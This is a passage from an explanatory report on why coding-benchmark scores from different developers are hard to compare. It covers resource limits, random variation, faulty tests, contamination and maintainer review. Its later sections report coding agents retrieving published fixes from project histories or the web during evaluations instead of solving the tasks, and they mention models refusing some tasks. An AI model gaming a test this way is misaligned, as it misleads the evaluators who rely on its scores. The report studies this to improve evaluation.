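Up to about three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. The score barely moved, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only another 1.6, so the agent was solving tasks that it couldn't solve before. It could now install large packages, start demanding processes and run memory-intensive test suites.

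Resource limits could affect a comparison on one task, which involves fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some models start by installing a large set of Python data-science packages, and under strict limits the container runs out of memory before they write any code. Others implement the mathematics with Python's standard library and stay within the limit, so generous limits help the first group more. Anthropic saw the overall effect of resource limits, to varying degrees, in several Claude models but hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models. The experiment makes it plausible that resource limits could change model rankings, but it doesn't demonstrate that they do.

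The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems 10 times each and found that five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. It recommends that benchmarks specify the guaranteed amount and the limit at which a run is killed. The two should be far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes but close enough that the score stays about the same at either end. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met both conditions.

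Time limits and network speed can also affect scores. Anthropic's staff noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because the API responds more slowly when it is busy, but they didn't measure this. The company advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

### The launch tables of September 2026

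Four developers released models within about a week in early September 2026, and all four published scores on the coding benchmark DeepSWE. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) traced the sources of the numbers in their comparison tables.

| Model | Developer | DeepSWE score at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 75.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 73.7% |
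| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 67.4% |

These scores come from different experiments. Meta tested its own model and took its competitors' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard. Google used the same leaderboard for DeepSWE, another for Terminal-Bench 4.0, and the competing developers' published figures for some other benchmarks. The top three models are within 1.7 points of each other, which is less than the scaffold or the memory limit can add, so their order means very little. Fable 5.1 trails by more than 6 points, which is harder to dismiss, but mismatched scaffolds could still account for much of the gap.

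OpenAI's table, too, seems to include scores that OpenAI didn't measure itself. Its Terminal-Bench 4.0 row repeats four numbers from Anthropic's table and one from Google's alongside GPT-6 Astra's score.

When developers compare a new model with its competitors, using the competitors' published scores can be fairer than trying to run unfamiliar models themselves. The comparison can still be unfair, because the new model gets the latest scaffold, the highest effort setting and perhaps a search for the best configuration, while its competitors may appear with older scores or lower settings.

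The same model can also have very different scores in two tables. Anthropic and Meta both report higher AutomationBench scores for Claude Opus 5 than for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two companies' scores differ.

| Model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

A reader who took the Opus score from Anthropic and the GPT score from Meta would put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead by almost 20 points.

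## Random variation and the number of tasks and runs needed

Two evaluators who use the same snapshot, host, scaffold and settings can still get different scores by chance. Part of the variation comes from the tasks. A benchmark's 500 problems are a sample of those its designers could have chosen, and another 500 might favour a different model. The rest comes from the model, which can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise.

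Repeating the benchmark reduces only the variation between runs. Suppose, as in one of Wang's examples, that model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, model B gets 52, and each model gives the same answers every time. B will lead by 2 in every rerun. But each model's score would typically shift by about 5 on a new set of 100 questions, so B may be no better than A.

### Variation at temperature zero

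A language model can give different answers to identical requests even at temperature zero, where in theory the answers should be identical. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

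The cause is rounding, which can change the choice between two nearly tied tokens. A computer that keeps three digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds 4 + 4 first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order of additions on a server depends partly on the size of the batch it is processing, which depends on how many other customers are using it at that moment.

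Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers using software that keeps the order of calculations the same whatever the batch size. In a separate test with a smaller model, this software took 42 seconds to do work that otherwise took 26.

Other customers' requests can also affect how a mixture-of-experts model processes a token, because the model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. Karvonen and colleagues point out that experts can have limited capacity, so which ones handle a token may depend on what else is in the batch.

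A model's score can also vary with the hardware it runs on. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On easy LiveCodeBench problems, the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the 12 combinations was between 0.8 and 2.3 points with a common 16-bit number format, and below 0.4 points with 32-bit arithmetic. Evaluators can switch to 32-bit arithmetic on their own machines but not on a commercial API. Fixing the seed doesn't remove the variation, because the seed controls the random choice of tokens and not the rounding in the arithmetic (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

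### 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) made the largest measurement of this variation in coding agents, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran three open-weight models in two scaffolds on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 10 times at each model's recommended temperature and 10 times at zero. Qwen3-32B is a general model, DeepSWE-preview is the same model with further training on coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger code-specialised model. The table shows the mean resolve rate over 10 runs, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

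| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

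The best and worst of the 10 runs in each configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent will differ by 3 points or more about one time in six.

Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation in any of the six pairs, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores. Lowering it changes the behaviour under test, and can reduce variation between runs while making the score depend more on which questions are in the benchmark. For example, a model that would answer one question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time may start always getting the first right and the second wrong.

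An example from Bjarnason and colleagues shows how a trivial difference can decide whether a model solves a task. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a Django issue. One continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked inside a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

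An agent's total score can stay stable across runs even when the tasks it solves change. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of an early scaffold with GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite that each scored between 17.3% and 18.7% but together solved 32.7% of the tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore recommend reporting pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, together with pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, so it solved fewer than half as many tasks on all five attempts as on an average single attempt.

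They also calculate how many runs each agent needs. For a true gap of Δ and a standard deviation between runs of σ:

runs per agent = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 to 80% power. The table gives the results for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their data.

| True gap | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
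|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three runs, a common choice, are too few to rank systems that perform similarly. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared combinations of a coding agent and a model by their averages over three runs, and found that the weaker combination scored higher in 28% to 44% of the possible selections of runs.

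Bjarnason and colleagues' formula treats the 500 tasks as fixed. Nine runs per agent can therefore show that agent A beats agent B by two points on SWE-bench Verified, but not that A would win on another 500 issues of the same kind. Extra runs also cannot correct a systematic effect, such as a memory limit that hurts one model more than another.

### Standard errors and paired comparisons

If a model attempts each of n tasks once and solves a share p of them, the standard error of its score is:

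SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 500 tasks and a score of 70%, the standard error is 2.05 points, so the 95% interval is about ±4 points (1.96 standard errors). This interval covers chance variation from both the choice of tasks and the model's runs, provided that the tasks are independent draws from a larger pool.

To compare two models, an evaluator could combine their standard errors, but this wastes information when both attempted the same tasks. Models tend to find the same tasks hard, so much of the luck in the choice of tasks affects both scores equally and cancels out. A paired comparison uses only the tasks on which the models disagree. If d is the share of such tasks and δ is the gap between the scores:

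SE of the difference = √((d − δ²) / n)

Suppose that A solves 365 of 500 tasks (73%) and B solves 350 (70%), with these results:

| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 307 | 58 |
| A fails | 43 | 92 |

The two models disagree on 101 of the 500 tasks, with A alone solving 58 and the other model alone solving 43. The share of tasks on which they disagree, d, is therefore about 0.20, and A's lead, δ, is 0.03. The standard error is √((0.20 − 0.0009) / 500), or 2.0 points, so the 95% interval for A's lead is 3 ± 3.9 points, or −0.9 to 6.9. The data therefore don't establish which model is better. An unpaired calculation would give ±5.6 points. Under McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results of this kind, a split at least as uneven as 58 to 43 would occur about 16% of the time if each model were equally likely to be the one that solved each of the 101 tasks.

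The number of tasks needed to detect a gap with 80% power follows from the same quantities:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

Reliably detecting a 3-point gap between two models whose results differ on 20% of tasks takes about 1,700 tasks, more than three times the size of SWE-bench Verified. Solving the formula for the gap instead gives the smallest gap that a benchmark can reliably detect with one attempt per task.

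| Tasks | Example | 20% disagreement | 30% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 15 points | 18 points |
| 89 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 13 | 16 |
| 500 | SWE-bench Verified | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| 2,294 | Full SWE-bench | 2.6 | 3.2 |

These approximations are rough for the smallest benchmarks, but an exact argument supports a similar conclusion. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) points out that McNemar's test can't reach the 5% level with fewer than six disagreements, even if all of them favour the same model. A lead smaller than 6/n, where n is the number of tasks, therefore can't be significant at that level. On a 48-task version of SWE-bench, the minimum is 12.5 points, and in simulations with realistic disagreements, 80% power required a gap of 20.7 points.

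Strong models often disagree, meaning that one solves a task and another doesn't, even when their scores are equal. In *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, Ehrenberg (2026) reports a three-way tie between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which each solved 33 of 95 tasks. All three models solved 13 of the 95, and at least one solved 55. These counts imply that any two of the models disagreed on an average of 28 tasks, or 29%. Ehrenberg writes that the three "stand alone" because the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, is over 4 points behind. If Opus 4.8 disagrees with them about as often, the paired interval for a single run is ±11 points, so that gap isn't evidence of a separate top group.

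### More tasks or more runs

Repeated runs help more in a comparison than in a single score. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the score from one run has a total standard error of about 2.2 points; variation between runs alone would give 1.1. Averaging 10 runs would reduce the total only to about 1.9, because it would not reduce the error from the choice of tasks.

A paired comparison cancels most of the noise from the choice of tasks. Wang found across many benchmarks that the noise between runs is usually larger than the task noise that remains. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of tasks was typically less than half the standard error from rerunning the models. If the ratio were exactly half in the worked example, averaging five runs per model would narrow the interval from ±3.9 to about ±2.4 points, so the interval around a 3-point lead would exclude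 zero. On HumanEval, Wang estimates that pairing alone reduces the smallest significant difference from 11 points to 8, and pairing combined with averaging over runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

The right analysis is to average each task's runs first and then compute the standard error across tasks. Treating five attempts at each of 89 tasks as 445 independent results makes the confidence interval too narrow, because attempts at the same task are not independent.

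Benchmark designers tend to use fewer tasks when each one takes a long time. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* reports that the benchmark gives each model five attempts at each of 34 tasks, with up to 20 hours per attempt. The repeated attempts remove much of the random variation between runs, but the result can still depend heavily on which tasks were chosen.

### Tasks from the same project

The formulas assume that tasks are independent, but tasks from the same codebase are not. A model that has learned Django's structure well has an advantage on every Django issue. Django issues make up nearly half of SWE-bench Verified and, by Epoch AI's count, 850 of the 2,294 tasks in the full benchmark.

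Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the correlations between results in the same group:

SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different tasks from the same project, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum includes each such pair in both orders. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this correction tripled the standard error.

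Even a weak correlation matters when one group is so large. Suppose that 225 of 500 tasks come from Django, that the results of any two Django tasks have a correlation of 0.01, and that the other tasks are independent. The variance of the overall score doubles, and the interval around a 70% score grows from ±4.0 to ±5.7 points. In a paired comparison, the relevant correlation is between the differences in the two models' scores on each task, so clustering widens the interval most when one model is unusually good at Django.

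The correction works best with many groups of similar size, but SWE-bench has 12 projects of very unequal size. Reporting the Django tasks separately from the rest is a simple additional check. If A leads on both parts, its lead doesn't come from one project alone.

### False winners on leaderboards

Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, an archived leaderboard with 142 entries, gives a 95% interval for each of the top ten.

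| Rank | Score | 95% interval | Agent and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.7% | 82.6–86.8% | NexAU-AHE with GPT-5.5 |
| 2 | 84.5% | 81.9–87.1% | LemonHarness with several models |
| 3 | 83.1% | 81.0–85.2% | Capy with GPT-5.5 |
| 4 | 82.2% | 80.0–84.4% | Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 |
| 5 | 82.2% | 79.4–85.0% | Polaris with several models |
| 6 | 80.2% | 78.1–82.3% | WOZCODE with Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 7 | 80.2% | 77.6–82.8% | TongAgents with Gemini 3.1 Pro |
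| 8 | 79.9% | 76.9–82.9% | LemonHarness with several models |
| 9 | 78.4% | 76.2–80.6% | SageAgent with GPT-5.3-Codex |
| 10 | 77.3% | 75.1–79.5% | Droid with GPT-5.3-Codex |

The leader's interval overlaps those of six of the other nine entries. Overlap is only a rough guide to whether two entries differ, because the interval for a difference is narrower than the two intervals added together. For example, the intervals for NexAU-AHE and TongAgents overlap slightly, but their gap of 4.5 points exceeds the ±3.3 for the difference between them. The leader's leads over the second to fifth entries are all within the margin of error. Snorkel AI states that the "rank order is real", but these intervals don't support that for the top five.

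The published intervals are also probably too narrow. Wang criticises the Terminal-Bench developers for basing their intervals only on variation between runs. If each entry averages five attempts per task, an interval that also accounted for the choice of the 89 tasks would be about ±6 points for the leader. Anthropic's standard error of 1.6 to 2 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 also seems to leave out the choice of tasks, since a single attempt at 66 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points. GPT-6 Astra's 2.1-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 is therefore even weaker evidence of a real difference than Anthropic's standard error implies.

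Testing many pairs of models also produces false positives. Ten models make 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, two or three differences would still come out significant at the 5% level on average. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it to about 0.001. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the differences declared significant. After applying that method, *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* found no significant differences on SciCode, a benchmark with 65 tasks.

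The top entries on SWE-bench Verified are too close to rank. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, applied McNemar's test to each neighbouring pair among the top 30 entries, and none of the 29 pairs differed significantly, even without any correction. The first two entries each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. On the larger SWE-bench test set, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly. Neighbouring entries are the hardest to tell apart, so the first and thirtieth entries on Verified may still differ clearly.

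The highest of many scores is also likely to be too high. If ten equally good configurations each run once, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the best score will be about 2.3 points above their true level on average. The same bias arises when a developer tries several effort settings and publishes the best result, as OpenAI did in its launch table for GPT-6 Astra. Running the winner again and reporting only the new score removes the bias from lucky runs, but new tasks are needed to remove the bias from tasks that happened to suit the winner.

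## Faulty tasks, leaked answers and benchmark versions

Even a carefully matched set-up gives misleading scores if the tasks are faulty or the answers have leaked. Hidden tests can reject correct code or accept wrong code, and the answer may be in a model's training data or available online during the test. How much these problems distort a comparison depends on whether they affect every model equally. If 30 of 500 tasks are impossible for every model, each score is up to 6 points too low, but the ranking stays the same. If one model passes those 30 because it has memorised the published fixes, it gains 6 points over an equally capable rival.

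### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI has audited two of the best-known repository benchmarks. It published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* in February 2026 and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about SWE-bench Pro, in July.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks reviewed in detail | 138 of 500, which OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs | 286 of 731, which an automated filter had flagged |
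| Reviewers | At least six software engineers per task | AI agents with a researcher's final judgement and, separately, five engineers per task |
| Faulty tasks | 82 (59.4% of those reviewed) | 200 according to the agent review, 249 according to the engineers |
| Share of the whole benchmark | At least 16% | 27% or 34% |

In SWE-bench Verified, the most common fault was a test that required one particular implementation. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool use Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description doesn't mention, so correct solutions that use another name fail. Other tests checked for features that the description left out. OpenAI picked tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 16% is a minimum because OpenAI didn't review the other 362 tasks. Epoch AI had earlier estimated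 an error rate of 5–10%.

OpenAI described the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model. Claude Fable 5's score of 95% casts doubt on this. If Fable 5 attempted all 500 tasks with the original tests, it failed 25, so it passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. Either many of these tasks are easier than the reviewers thought, or the model guessed or remembered details that the descriptions leave out.

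OpenAI found some faults in SWE-bench Pro that lower scores and others that raise them. Overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions make correct solutions fail, while weak tests let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in the February audit and retracted the recommendation in July. Its own models compete on these benchmarks and sometimes did badly on Pro. For example, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex agent scored 31 on the Pro component of an Artificial Analysis index and between 64 and 84 on the other components.

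Other reviewers confirm that Pro had serious faults. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, audited 100 random tasks with Claude's help and found that weak tests were the most common problem. One task's tests required a wrong answer because the project's developers had made a mistake, which they later corrected. Scale AI, which released the benchmark, has since overhauled it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) discarded 89 of the 731 tasks and repaired 391. Most of the repairs were to grading software, so these numbers don't mean that two-thirds of the tasks had wrong answers.

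### Faults that affect models unequally

A grading fault can penalise a model for working carefully. Some tasks in the original SWE-bench Pro required changes to a sample configuration file that the hidden tests also used. When an agent updated the file, as a careful developer would, the grading software could not install the tests and recorded a failure. Dan and colleagues found 44 such failures, all in runs of Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3.

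Repairing a benchmark can change the gaps between models. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 to produce version 2.1. Some had broken when outside software changed, some allowed too little memory or time, and some had instructions that didn't match the tests. Most of the rerun combinations of agent and model improved, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1%. Work by Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, contributed to 11 of the fixes. Model developers tend to notice faults in tasks that their own models fail, so a developer's fixes may favour its models even if every fix is correct.

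Weak tests can also favour some systems. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used language models to write stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified. They first added tests for code that the fix affected but the original tests never ran. They then generated plausible but wrong patches that passed, and wrote further tests to catch them. In one Django task, 25 patches had passed the original tests although they failed on any password that wasn't stored as text.

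The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 previously passing patches (19.8%) from the top 30 agents. TRAE, an agent using the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. The runner-up, which used Gemini 3 Pro, fell from 77.4% to 65.4% but moved up to first place.

These two drops differ by 4.6 points, or 23 tasks, which is large compared with the leads at the top of the table. The agents used different scaffolds, so the difference may not come from the models. A model wrote the new tests, so some of the rejected patches may also be correct. Neighbouring entries among the top 30 were already too close to rank, so the reshuffling is not very surprising. *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier project, added fewer tests and corrected the software that reads test results, which also changed 11 of 45 rankings on SWE-bench Verified.

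### Contamination in the training data

Tests that require unstated details give an advantage to models that have seen the fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of these tasks required a new Django parameter, `edit_only`, that the description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

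OpenAI then looked for contamination in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 prompted each model for up to 15 turns to elicit details of the task. GPT-5 could see the human fix, so a separate model checked that its prompts hadn't revealed too much. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a short hint, and Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave the precise code change for a task when given only the task's identifier. All three had evidently seen some of the benchmark during training. OpenAI published examples instead of a contamination rate for each model, so the audit doesn't show which developer's models benefited most. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro.

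Failing to find such examples would not prove that a model is uncontaminated, because a model may use what it has learned without being able to recite it. Developers of closed models keep their training data secret, and the models often return only text. With an open-weight model, anyone can also compute the probability it assigns to the published fix. But *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods based on such probabilities on three models with public training data. For projects that were in the data, the methods could hardly distinguish the fixes that were included from those that weren't, with AUCs close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Contamination therefore can't be ruled out for an open-weight model either, unless its developer publishes the training data.

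Wu and colleagues propose an indirect method for identifying contaminated tasks. They first test whether a model can complete rare, distinctive snippets from a project, which suggests that the project was in its training data. They then check whether the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cut-off, the date its training data ends. If both hold, they count the task as contaminated. The table shows the best leaderboard entry for each of five models on SWE-bench Verified, with and without these tasks.

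| Model | All 500 tasks | Remaining tasks | Number remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed | 78.8% | 74.7% | 174 |
| Claude 4 | 76.8% | 70.1% | 174 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 149 |
| Qwen3-Coder (open-weight) | 69.6% | 62.6% | 174 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (open-weight) | 42.0% | 26.4% | 144 |

The order stays the same, and the four strongest models lose between 4 and 7 points each. Part of that loss is probably due to the remaining tasks being harder, rather than to contamination. Tasks that would take a developer more than an hour make up 9% of the full benchmark but 15% of the set of 174. On tasks rated at 15 to 60 minutes, none of the four changed by more than 2 points, though DeepSeek-V3 fell from 34% to 23%.

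These results give little reason to think that contamination determined the ranking of the leading models of 2025, or that it favoured closed models over open ones. They are weaker evidence that the remaining tasks are clean. The first step found every project in the training data of every closed model examined, so the labels for those models depend only on whether the fix was still in the code at the cut-off date. A developer that trained on projects' full histories would also have included fixes that were no longer in the code by then.

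Some benchmark designers instead compare models' patches with the published fix. *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in distributed systems, found that 44 of 204 successful patches shared no line with the human fix. The transcripts behind the 53 most similar patches showed no strong evidence of memorisation. *SWE Atlas* (2026) also found too little similarity to suggest that models were copying from memory. Both papers acknowledge that such comparisons can't rule out leaked answers. A simple bug may have only one sensible fix, and a model that remembers the idea behind a fix can write it differently.

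### Newer tasks and private code

The most direct protection against leaked answers is to use tasks that didn't exist when the developer collected the model's training data. Comparing several models this way requires tasks newer than the latest cut-off date among them. Outsiders have to trust the dates that developers give, and some developers give none. Wu and colleagues assumed a cut-off three months before release for models with no stated date. A lower score on newer tasks doesn't show how much contamination raised an older score, because the newer tasks may be harder.

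Newly written tasks avoid the problem of published fixes. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 original tasks in 91 open-source projects, whose maintainers never received the solutions. Models may still know the projects, which helps them find the right file. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models recalled the relevant file path up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% for other projects. Future models may also train on DeepSWE's tasks and reference solutions, because its developer, Datacurve, has published them.

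Private code gives stronger protection, but the resulting benchmarks are small and hard to check. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports results on ten tasks from codebases that the company licensed from other businesses. It ran eight combinations of model and agent eight times on each task. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, and the best open-weight model, GLM 5.3, scored 28.8%. With only ten tasks, one task that Fable 5.1 always solved and GLM 5.3 never solved could account for the whole gap. Testing a closed model also requires sending the tasks to its developer's servers, so they don't stay entirely private.

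### Answers that agents find during the test

An agent that has never seen a fix in training may still find it during the test, on the public web or in the project's stored history. Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, had a second AI agent read the transcripts of 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). This agent judged that the model had retrieved the published fix in 63% of the successful runs instead of working it out. Cursor then removed the project histories, blocked most internet access and reran both SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages.

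| Benchmark | Model | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 (max effort) | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 (max effort) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | 77.8% | 74.4% |
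| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 (max effort) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Leaked answers clearly distort comparisons, unlike impossible tasks. On SWE-bench Multilingual, restricting access cut Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 from 13.4 points to 7.6. Composer 2.5 fell from ninth to last among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Cursor tested. The effect also varies between models from the same developer, since the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on either benchmark.

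A model that retrieves a fix may still be able to write one itself. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of Opus 4.8's 87.1% on SWE-bench Pro, but its score fell by only 14 points without retrieval, so the model could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks unaided. Dan and colleagues report a similar result for an unnamed leading model. It copied published fixes on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of them when the researchers blocked its access to GitHub.

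Cursor has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells Composer and promotes its own benchmark, CursorBench, which uses non-public code. But its own model's score dropped the most, and Dan and colleagues' result supports the main finding. The size of the effect depends on the set-up. Cursor used older copies of the test environments, made before SWE-bench's maintainers removed later project history. It also notes that the wording of the prompt changes how often models look for fixes. In Dan and colleagues' runs with an open network, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites on only 5% of tasks.

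Datacurve also found large differences between model families. In the conference talk *DeepSWE*, Shi (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover fixes from project histories in 25% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 18%. The Gemini models averaged about 1%, and the GPT models never did it. Shi doesn't say how many runs these figures cover, and Datacurve sells training data for coding models. Opus 4.6 could make these attempts in 25% of runs and still show only a tiny drop in Cursor's test, because an attempt can fail or the model can solve the task without it.

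In June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index because some models had copied solutions from project histories. GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 to 76 and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which scored 73. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so leaked answers may explain only part of the reversal.

### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

A patch can pass every test and still not be good enough to use. In a study published in March 2026 by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. GPT-5 and four Claude models wrote the patches, which covered 95 tasks. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch (accept it into the project) without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They also reviewed 47 of the original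 human fixes, all of which the projects had previously merged, and accepted only 68%.

METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24 points below the test scores. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The models could not revise their patches after feedback, as a human contributor could, so the study measures the quality of their first drafts, not the limit of what they can do.

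The gap distorts comparisons if it differs between models. The tests hardly separated GPT-5, which passed 61 of the 95 tasks, from Claude Opus 4, which passed 60, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which passed 63. The maintainers did find a difference, and METR describes GPT-5 as substantially weaker than the Claude models on code quality, which includes style and following a project's conventions. This suggests that the test scores overstated GPT-5's performance relative to the Claude models. But with about 60 patches per model, two merge rates would have to differ by about 18 percentage points to be clearly distinct, assuming the patches were independent. The study also used only one scaffold, and its newest model dates from 2025.

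In METR's study, which is also relevant to OpenAI's first audit, maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches from 27 tasks and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one task. OpenAI reviewed the tasks that were hardest for o3 and checked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, whereas METR checked whether they had rejected one that a maintainer would accept. These measures can differ because a patch can fail an unfair test and still be wrong for another reason. METR's sample is also small, so one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of almost 20%.

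### Saturation and benchmark versions

As models improve, faulty tasks make up a growing share of their remaining failures. Once the tasks are repaired, little room for improvement is left. On the 642 tasks of SWE-bench Pro V2, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4%, the open-weight Kimi K3 97.5% and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that memorisation may contribute to these scores, because the published solutions to the tasks are older than the models.

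They also offer a subset of 51 hard tasks. GPT-6 Astra solves 46 of these and Gemini 3.8 Flash solves 30, although the two are tied on the other 591. They chose the subset from tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. Because the tested models' own failures determined which tasks were included, their scores are hard to compare with those of models that weren't used in the selection.

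Other benchmarks change their tasks continually. Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and recalibrated the computing resources. Two of the eight were saturated, which the developers define as every model in the latest generation of every family solving the task in all five attempts. Removing such tasks widens the gaps between models. If model A solves 80 of 100 tasks and model B solves 76, dropping 20 tasks that both solve changes their scores to 75% and 70%, so A's lead grows from 4 points to 5. The models' order stays the same, but it can change when developers remove tasks for other reasons. They removed two of the eight because models refused to attempt them, which helps the models that refused most often.

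Terminal-Bench now uses its version number to tell evaluators what to do with old results.

| Part of the number that changes | Typical change | Old results |
|---|---|---|
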